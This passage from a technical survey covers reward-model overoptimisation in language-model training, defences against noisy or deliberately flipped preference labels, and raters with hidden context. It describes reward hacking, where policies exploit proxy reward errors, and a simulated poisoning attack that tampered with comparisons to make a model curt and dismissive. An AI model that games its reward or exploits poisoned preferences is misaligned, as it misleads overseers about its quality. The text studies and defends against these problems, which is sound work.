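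Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped. Training once on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

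The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. With it, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to make similar progress, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods.

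They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the model learned from, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4.

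Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a simplified model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even a perfect reading of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M answers. Separately, a KL divergence of K limits how far any policy can improve. Together these limits give

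gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

A developer should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing more risks overoptimisation and allowing less misses possible improvement.

The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, though √(log M) had a clearer advantage with larger proxies. Returns to data are small under either rule. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The researchers located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have in ordinary training.

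### Generative judges in training

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the proxy-and-gold design to judges that read two answers and write a verdict. The answers were short stories, which no program can check.

Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, and it did so on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts on about 21,800 other pairs as labels to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned to state a verdict immediately. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

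Each proxy then supplied the preferences for training a policy by online direct preference optimisation (DPO). At every step the policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the proxy compared them in both orders. The training program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. DPO uses the same logistic loss as reward-model training, but it scores an answer as a coefficient times the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y). Lowering the loss therefore makes the preferred story more probable relative to the rejected one.

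The researchers saved a snapshot of the policy's stories every ten steps. The gold judge and the proxy each compared stories in pairs. A separate Bradley–Terry fit for each judge turned its verdicts into ratings on the Elo scale, so a gold rating of 800 isn't equivalent to a proxy rating of 800.

On the fixed test of human stories, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the judges trained policies, answer-only judges usually gave better results:

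| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak gold rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

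The clearest decline occurred in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a thinking judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The drop in gold rating means that a story from step 320 would be preferred to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. At step 460, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge had a higher gold rating, at 542, but ratings fluctuated between snapshots, and the trained judge's policy had still been ahead at step 450. Across all eight pairings, policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

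Larger policies also peaked sooner than smaller ones when trained with thinking judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak's position by divergence instead of training steps.

A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. A thinking judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that two judges with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different pairs, and that some mistakes change the policy more than others. The fixed test contains human-written stories, but during training the judge compares the policy's own stories, which keep changing.

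Larger judges did help. In a simple fit to the 16 configurations, doubling an answer-only judge's size added about 136 points to the average of a policy's five best ratings, and doubling the policy's size added about 176. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best results among answer-only judges, but the 8-billion one did slightly better among thinking judges. In a separate set of runs, high values of the coefficient that holds the policy near its starting point mostly prevented improvement, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

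The gold judge also had faults. When the answer-only judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its gold peak began with the same line. The gold judge, which compared two stories at a time, still gave these policies high ratings. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy at their gold peaks and chose the answer-only one in only 42 of 80 cases. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model and may have shared preferences with the answer-only proxies. The two kinds of proxy differed in training method as well as format, and no people rated the policies' stories. The experiment shows that proxy and gold ratings can diverge sharply, but it is weak evidence that answer-only judges lead to better writing.

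### Centring the scores

One remedy is to discourage extreme scores while training the reward model. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces overoptimisation to the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes each score. Training with the plain Bradley–Terry loss makes the overall size of these lists vary too much, and a very large one can produce an extreme score. The proposed fix pushes the scores r₁, …, rₘ in each training batch to sum to zero. A simple way to do this is to add a penalty such as

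λ(r₁ + … + rₘ)²

to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The comparisons themselves don't conflict with this, because they leave the overall level of the scores free.

The penalty acts against a single outlier that nothing else in the batch balances. It doesn't directly limit the size of scores, since +10 and −10 sum to zero. Any broader effect must come indirectly, through how the penalty changes what the network learns.

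Reported results suggest that the penalty removes some errors. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with 8 billion parameters trained this way beat the best existing ones of that size by more than 5% on difficult preference tests. Shrinking the scores without changing their order would not have improved accuracy. After reinforcement learning with such a model, a policy's answers were 40% shorter and its win rate was 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with an AI judge. The benefit may not carry over to other settings. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a related penalty on the sum of each pair's two scores and left it out of its standard training method.

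### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and change the reward that the policy receives. Their method compares an answer's score r with the score r_ref of an answer from the starting policy:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference. Raising the new answer's score lead over the reference from 0 to 3 adds 0.45 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 9 adds only 0.002. Because the reward can't exceed 1, a policy also gains little from occasionally writing hugely overrated answers. If it writes them 1% of the time, they add at most 0.01 to its average reward.

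The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several kinds of reward, and an AI judge compared the resulting models with the starting policy. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged parameters | 60.7% |
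| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Bradley–Terry probability | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its ceiling depended on a running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. The unchanged score did so badly partly because the KL penalty was weak. In a separate test, a penalty ten times stronger also improved the win rate.

Further tests used four language models and another dataset. With the unchanged score, performance fell for three of the models and collapsed for two of those. The fourth, a Qwen3 model, improved steadily whether or not the score was changed. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained policy's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of the pairs, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

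This method mainly slows exploitation. The logistic curve always rises, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first still earns the highest reward, and best-of-n selection would pick the same answer as before. Fu and colleagues report only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. The main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the reward levelled off during this period, which developers could use as a signal to stop without needing a gold score.

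Bounding a reward has a drawback when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its reward were bounded.

### Adding marks for separate qualities

Extra information can correct errors that comparisons alone leave in place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on both comparisons and marks for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The loss adds two parts:

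L = Bradley–Terry loss + Σₖ (predicted mark k − actual mark k)²

The comparisons and the marks can come from different answers. Training on either adjusts the same internal features, which one output uses to compute the overall score and another uses to predict the marks. If raters in the comparisons happened to prefer longer answers, the network can still learn from the marks to distinguish length from correctness.

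The researchers trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and then optimised against them using prompts from a different collection. The gold score fell with two earlier methods, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. With the joint model, it rose under both forms of optimisation, even when the policy was rewarded only for the overall score. This suggests that the marks had improved the features behind that score.

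Training separate models on comparisons and on marks, then averaging their outputs, worked less well. It helped in reinforcement learning but did worse than a plain reward model in best-of-n selection, because the model trained on the smaller set of marks was weak.

Joint training therefore seems to remove some errors, but the tests were limited. Best-of-n selection used at most 405 answers, or about 5 nats, and the gold score came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average for the predicted marks, up to a constant. The theorem assumes the two kinds of judgement are positively related, and it covers only the marks the network predicts, which can be wrong for a new kind of answer.

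### Collecting new comparisons

Another way to remove errors is to compare the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and renew the reward model for each, the gold score becomes

gold = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, the peak is k times as far from the start and k times as high. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add together. It can hold only up to some number of stages, and the researchers did not test it.

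## Training on wrong or corrupted labels

New comparisons can correct a reward model only if their labels, the recorded choices between answers, are right. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes on comparisons with one correct answer, each rater would be wrong about 16% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. The real error rate could be much lower, because raters also disagree when two answers are nearly equal, which the Bradley–Terry model accounts for, or when they want different things from an answer. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

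### What random flips do

Suppose each label has a chance ε of pointing the wrong way. If raters truly prefer A to B with probability p, the share of comparisons that A wins on record is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference | Recorded preference | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
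|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better answer still wins most of its recorded comparisons, so the ranking stays the same. But large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, and at this flip rate no recorded gap can exceed 1.39, however much better one answer is. The recorded odds also no longer multiply as the model expects. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The flipped labels lower both recorded rates to 74%. Under the model, those rates imply that A should beat C 89% of the time, but the recorded rate is 79%. No set of scores can match all three recorded rates, even though the true preferences fit the model perfectly.

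### When someone chooses the flips

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and A has won 90 of its 100 comparisons with B. Random errors in 2,000 of the labels would leave A ahead, at about 74 to 26. But someone who deliberately reversed 41 of A's wins, about 0.4% of the data, would put B ahead, 51 to 49.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons between short stretches of simulated robot movement, reversing the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference. They then measured how much true reward the trained robot earned, as a fraction of what it earned when trained directly on the true reward. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, this fraction was 0.94 when the clearest 6% of labels were wrong, 0.84 at 12.5%, and 0.09 at 25%. Random flips at 25% would have preserved the order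 of every pair on average, but these errors all fell on the most informative comparisons.

### Reducing the pull of upsets

One defence is to change the loss so that a comparison moves the scores less when the lower-scored answer was chosen. If Δ is again the chosen answer's lead, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to Δ has size 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.998 when the chosen answer trails by 6 units.

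An alternative is to use 1 minus the win probability as the loss:

loss = 1 − σ(Δ)

pull = σ(Δ) × [1 − σ(Δ)]

Under the alternative loss, the pull is 0.25 when the scores are equal and shrinks as the gap grows in either direction, so an upset at a gap of 6 has a pull of only 0.0025. One expected win at that gap is enough to balance the upset, compared with about 400 under the standard loss.

This loss is also symmetric, meaning that the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to 1. Flipping a random fraction ε of labels therefore changes the average loss from ℓ to (1 − 2ε)ℓ + ε. As long as ε is below 1/2, the same scores minimise both.

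The drawback is that the loss no longer measures how strong a preference is. Whether A wins 51% or 74% of its comparisons with B, widening the gap in A's favour always lowers the average loss, so with a separate score for each answer the gap grows without limit. This matters because policy-gradient training depends on the sizes of these gaps. Training on this loss can also stall when the starting scores are badly wrong, because the correct labels that contradict them produce almost no gradient.

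### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a different approach, which leaves upsets at full strength. They worked mainly with DPO, where Δ comes from the policy's own probabilities instead of a reward model. Write ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) for the ordinary loss. Robust DPO replaces it with

[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes the average effect of flips. For example, with Δ = 2 in favour of the truly better answer, the ordinary loss on a correct label is 0.13. At ε = 20%, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. The average over four correct labels and one flipped one is again 0.13.

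Chowdhury and colleagues show that the correction adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to every label's pull on the score gap. At a 20% flip rate that amount is a third, so a label that contradicts a score gap of 6 has a pull of 1.33 instead of 0.998. Each wrong label therefore does more damage, but correct labels gain the same amount and outnumber the wrong ones. An older method, label smoothing, uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ), which subtracts ε from each pull. This keeps scores from becoming extreme, but it further shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

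The guarantee for robust DPO is that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

for d parameters and n comparisons. Matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that flips are random. In its simplest form it also covers only policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. For neural networks, the bound includes a further term that more data does not remove.

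In the main experiment, a GPT-2 model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons with clear differences and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning, the same correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

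These conditions were ideal because the flips were random and the method used their exact rate. For the real conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, Chowdhury and colleagues had to guess the rate, so they tried four values and got the best accuracy with 10%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting policy by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO.

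### A separate correction for each comparison

R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, doesn't require a flip rate. It gives every comparison its own correction c, which can explain away a surprising label, and charges a penalty for using it:

loss = −log σ(Δ + c) + λ|c|

Training alternates between finding the best c for the current scores and adjusting the scores. The best correction has a simple formula:

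c = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0)

Substituting c into the loss shows that R3M's penalty caps the size of each comparison's gradient at λ. When c is above zero, Δ + c equals log(1/λ − 1), so the corrected win probability is 1 − λ and the gradient size is exactly λ. Otherwise, the gradient size is the usual 1 − σ(Δ), which is at most λ. With λ = 0.5, an upset at a gap of 1 and an upset at a gap of 6 both have a gradient size of 0.5.

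The next table compares the methods when each answer has its own score. In the middle column, the true preference is 90% but 20% of labels are flipped, so the recorded preference is 74%. The last column shows the same settings with clean labels. An entry of 100% means the score gap grows without limit.

| Method | Pull of an upset at a gap of 6 | Fitted preference, 20% flipped | Fitted preference, clean labels |
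|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.998 | 74% | 90% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 20% | 0.80 | 64% | 74% |
| Robust DPO's correction, ε = 20% | 1.33 | 90% | 100% |
| Pull capped at 0.5 | 0.50 | 82% | 94% |
| 1 minus win probability | 0.0025 | 100% | 100% |

Only robust DPO's correction recovers the true preference from the flipped labels, and it overshoots if the labels don't contain the flips it assumes. A related problem arises when each pair is compared only once, because one response then has a perfect record against the other. The corrected loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so the shared network and early stopping have to limit the scores.

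Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true rewards about as accurately from partly corrupted labels as from clean ones if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant error rate, such as 10% of all labels, doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty to a value equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for c. The standard pull never reaches 1, so the correction is always zero at this value. The theorem as stated therefore describes ordinary training and doesn't show that the cap helps.

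The evidence for the cap is experimental. In the robot tests, R3M had a higher average return than the standard loss in 26 of 27 settings, although results varied widely between runs. Results were still poor with the most damaging label errors. When the clearest 25% of labels were reversed, R3M raised HalfCheetah's result only from 0.09 to 0.21.

Bukharin and colleagues also added the cap to DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on public comparisons with no added errors. Claude 3, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's dialogue answers to the starting model's in 63.5% of cases, compared with 57.2% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.0%. Running DPO twice, with doubtful pairs dropped before the second run, did slightly better on summaries but took twice the compute.

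R3M gave a non-zero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 disagreed with these labels more often than with the rest, which suggests that some were mistakes. But the percentages depend on λ, so they aren't estimates of the error rate. With λ = 0.2, for example, R3M would correct every comparison in which the chosen answer had less than an 80% predicted chance of being preferred, including many that the model had predicted correctly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulated a method of this type on data where only clear-cut comparisons had wrong labels. The method flagged 99% of the wrong labels but also 35% of the correct ones, so only 19% of its flags were right.

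### Repairing the table of comparisons

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) cleans the data before training. The method needs many answers to the same prompt and many comparisons between them. It arranges the comparisons in a table of win rates, with one row and one column per answer, and then converts each win rate to log-odds.

Odds multiply under the Bradley–Terry model, so log-odds add. In a table of pairwise log-odds, the entry for A and C must equal the entry for A and B plus the entry for B and C, and the same holds with any other answer in place of B. If someone tampers with the entry for A and C, the sums through other answers still give the original value, which exposes the false entry. A table that has not been tampered with has a rank of at most 2, and tampering usually raises the rank.

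The algorithm looks for the best way to write the observed table as

observed log-odds = consistent table + corrections

where the consistent table has rank 2 and only a few corrections are non-zero. It then ranks the answers by how many others each one beats in the consistent table. If some comparisons are missing, an extra step first fills them in.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, this recovers a nearly correct ranking with high probability, whatever the size or direction of the tampering. For the Bradley–Terry model, the number of corrupted comparisons per answer can be at most n/(1024μ²), where n is the number of answers and μ, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the table's structure is spread. With fewer than 1,024 answers, the theorem doesn't cover even one corrupted comparison. The theorem also requires thousands of independent comparisons of every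 pair.

The method did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. On a prompt with 15 answers, it recovered the original table exactly after the researchers corrupted 10% of the 105 pairs. Adding 15 artificial bad answers, which every real answer was assumed to beat, raised the share of corrupted pairs it could correct to 40%. But the original table was computed from GPT-4's ratings of the answers, so it followed the Bradley–Terry formula without any noise.

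Nguyen and colleagues also simulated an attack on training. They took answers by 34 models to 80 prompts and added five dismissive replies to each prompt, such as one telling users to find the information themselves. They then altered the comparisons so that these replies ranked highest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the top-ranked answers became curt and dismissive, and its average answer shrank from about 1,725 characters to 170. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 0.00%, compared with 8.20% after training on the original data.

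Training on the repaired data gave a win rate of 10.84%. This shows that the repair removed the attack. The improvement over the original data is probably due to chance in sampling or training, because the original table already fit the model exactly and had no errors to remove.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single label gives little evidence about whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate the limit for an idealised case in which the true scores are known and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. The best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the gap between the two true scores. This probability is 27% at a gap of 1 and 10% at a gap of 2.2. Finding every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require gaps of about 10, where preferences are nearly certain.

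Records of who made each judgement help, because one rater's labels can be assessed together. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each rater k a reliability ηₖ. The probability that rater k prefers i to j is

ηₖ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 describes a rater who chooses at random, and 0 describes one who always reports the opposite of an honest judgement. Fitting the model estimates the scores and reliabilities together. A rater who often contradicts well-supported scores gets a lower reliability η, so their labels count for less. If η falls below 0.5, the model treats their labels as evidence for the opposite preference.

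This model also reduces the pull of upsets, by an amount that depends on the rater. At a gap of 6, the pull of an upset is 0.998 if η is 1, 0.19 if η is 0.99, and 0.02 if η is 0.9. Even when η is 0.99, a rater error is a more likely explanation for such a label than a result that should happen once in 400 comparisons.

Reliability estimates are imprecise when each rater has judged only a few pairs. If a rater with a reliability of 80% judges 20 pairs with known answers, the standard error of the estimate is 9 percentage points. After 1,000 pairs, it is about 1 point. A Bayesian version starts each rater from a prior, much as Newman's version does for strengths. For example, with a prior equivalent to eight right judgements and two wrong ones, a rater who got the first three pairs wrong would have an estimated reliability of 62% instead of zero.

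Fitting the model also requires assuming that most raters are honest. As Luo and colleagues note for their model, reversing every label and every reliability leaves the likelihood unchanged. If a coordinated group supplies most of the labels, the method can produce the group's scores and mark the honest raters as unreliable.

### Tests on language models

Many preference datasets don't identify the rater, so newer methods estimate how reliable each label is. *RE-PO* (2025) calculates how likely each label is to be right and gives doubtful ones less weight. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its version of DPO scored 44.1 on one of the two AlpacaEval 2 measures, compared with 41.3 for label smoothing, 39.3 for a robust loss called Hölder-DPO, and 37.3 for robust DPO. The ranking was the same on the other measure.

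*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested losses with the symmetry described above. On Anthropic's dialogue data, flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%. Robust DPO did no better, falling to 79.7%. The sigmoid loss, usually defined as 1 minus the win probability, fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1 point, so most of these differences are small.

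In RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1, which plays the same role as a rater's η. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy's scores clearly contradict the label. They compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, which estimates whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or tied and mixes the corresponding losses. They used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 comparisons. The table gives win rates, measured with a reward model, against DPO trained on unflipped labels. Label smoothing and robust DPO were given the true flip rate.

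| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two newer methods did equally well, and neither got worse as the flip rate rose. It is less clear whether they achieved this by finding the wrong labels. When 20% of labels were flipped, 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on them, as it would by chance. RW-DPO did better than chance but flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been deliberately flipped. They may have been correcting mistakes already in the data, or changing training in some other way that raised their scores from the judging reward model.

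Luo and colleagues' simulations, in which the true preferences are known, help to separate errors in the size of the scores from errors in the direction of preference. Random flips mostly distorted the size, and robust methods reduced some of that distortion. RW-DPO cut the overall error from 0.632 to 0.381. But the angle between the learned and true directions, which determines how answers rank, hardly changed: it was 0.383 for DPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers, DPO's angle rose to 0.591. The best robust method reduced it only to 0.566, while training on corrected labels would have given 0.153.

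### Shared biases and useful upsets

A preference for longer answers is a bias of this second kind. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 70% of raters choose the longer one. The standard loss gives the longer answer a lead of 0.85. The labels favouring it agree with the fitted scores, so nothing marks them as wrong, and the upsets are the 30% of labels that favour the shorter answer. Capping each label's pull at 0.5 raises the longer answer's lead to 1.30, and the loss based on win probability makes the lead grow without limit. A robust loss can therefore strengthen a bias that most raters share. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats corrupted labels and a bias towards long answers as separate problems, and observes that most methods address only one.

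Sound minority judgements can also look like errors, as when nine raters prefer a fluent answer and the tenth rejects it after noticing that it is false. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their method could mistake minority groups for attackers. They suggest listing every entry it changes so that people can review the changes.

Discarding upsets removes good evidence even when many labels are wrong. Suppose there are 100 comparisons with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%. On average, the record contains 26 upsets, of which 18 are flipped labels and 8 are honest judgements. Deleting all 26 leaves 74 wins and no losses, which makes the fitted gap unlimited even though the true gap is finite.

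This drawback is greatest when a policy has learned to exploit the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates a flattering phrase by 6 units, and developers collect new comparisons to correct it. The first honest label against the phrase contradicts the scores as strongly as a careless click would. Under the loss based on win probability, about 400 such labels are needed to produce the same gradient as one label under the standard loss.

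When a comparison produces a large upset, asking more judges about the same pair is safer than automatically reducing the comparison's weight. If judges err independently 20% of the time on clear-cut comparisons, three judges will all be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the extra judges also favor longer responses, they will tend to repeat the original error.

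## Raters who disagree, duplicate answers and strategic raters

Careful raters can disagree because they want different things from an answer, and then each label is right for the person who gave it. The methods for corrupted labels still treat a minority judgement as a possible mistake. A reward model combines all the raters' judgements into one score, and the way it does so favours some raters over others.

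### Preferences the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or the time of year. Its main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

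Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the two possible answers have these values to each group:

| Answer | High-income users | Low-income users | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

A Bradley–Terry fit gives the second answer a lead of 1.39, although the first is worth more than twice as much on average.

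The data don't contain the information needed to correct this. If the grant were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10, every student would still make the same choice, but the first answer's average value would be 0.6, below 0.8. No method that uses only the choices can rank the answers correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Raters with weak preferences choose less consistently, so noisy choices carry some information about preference strength. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this isn't enough to recover the raters' average scores if nobody records who made each choice. For example, two populations can both choose B over A two times in three but have different average scores. In one, every rater scores B 0.69 higher than A. In the other, half the raters favour B by 6.9 and the other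 half favour A by 0.69, so B's average lead is 3.1.

Numerical scores show how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, which a pairwise choice does not record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that regression on each rater's true values recovers the average of those values. In practice, however, raters use the scale differently, and a rater who wants more influence can exaggerate.

### Learning a distribution of scores

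Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each answer, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each answer. The spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

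They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models were trained on the combined data, without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

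| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
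| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped when the researchers ranked answers by its 1st percentile, a pessimistic score that only 1% of the distribution falls below, but not when they ranked them by its mean. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful, so it scores differently on the two standards and its distribution is wide. The researchers tested only which answer each reward model preferred and did not train a policy.

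Pessimism penalizes any answer that divides raters, which could include the one about the Pell Grant. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell described the method's main use as detecting hidden context. In the first version, the observed answers explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A drop like that is a reason for developers to look for a missing variable.

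Other methods try to separate the raters' preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a reward model that infers a hidden variable for each user and uses it to adjust its scores. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

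### Two tests from voting theory

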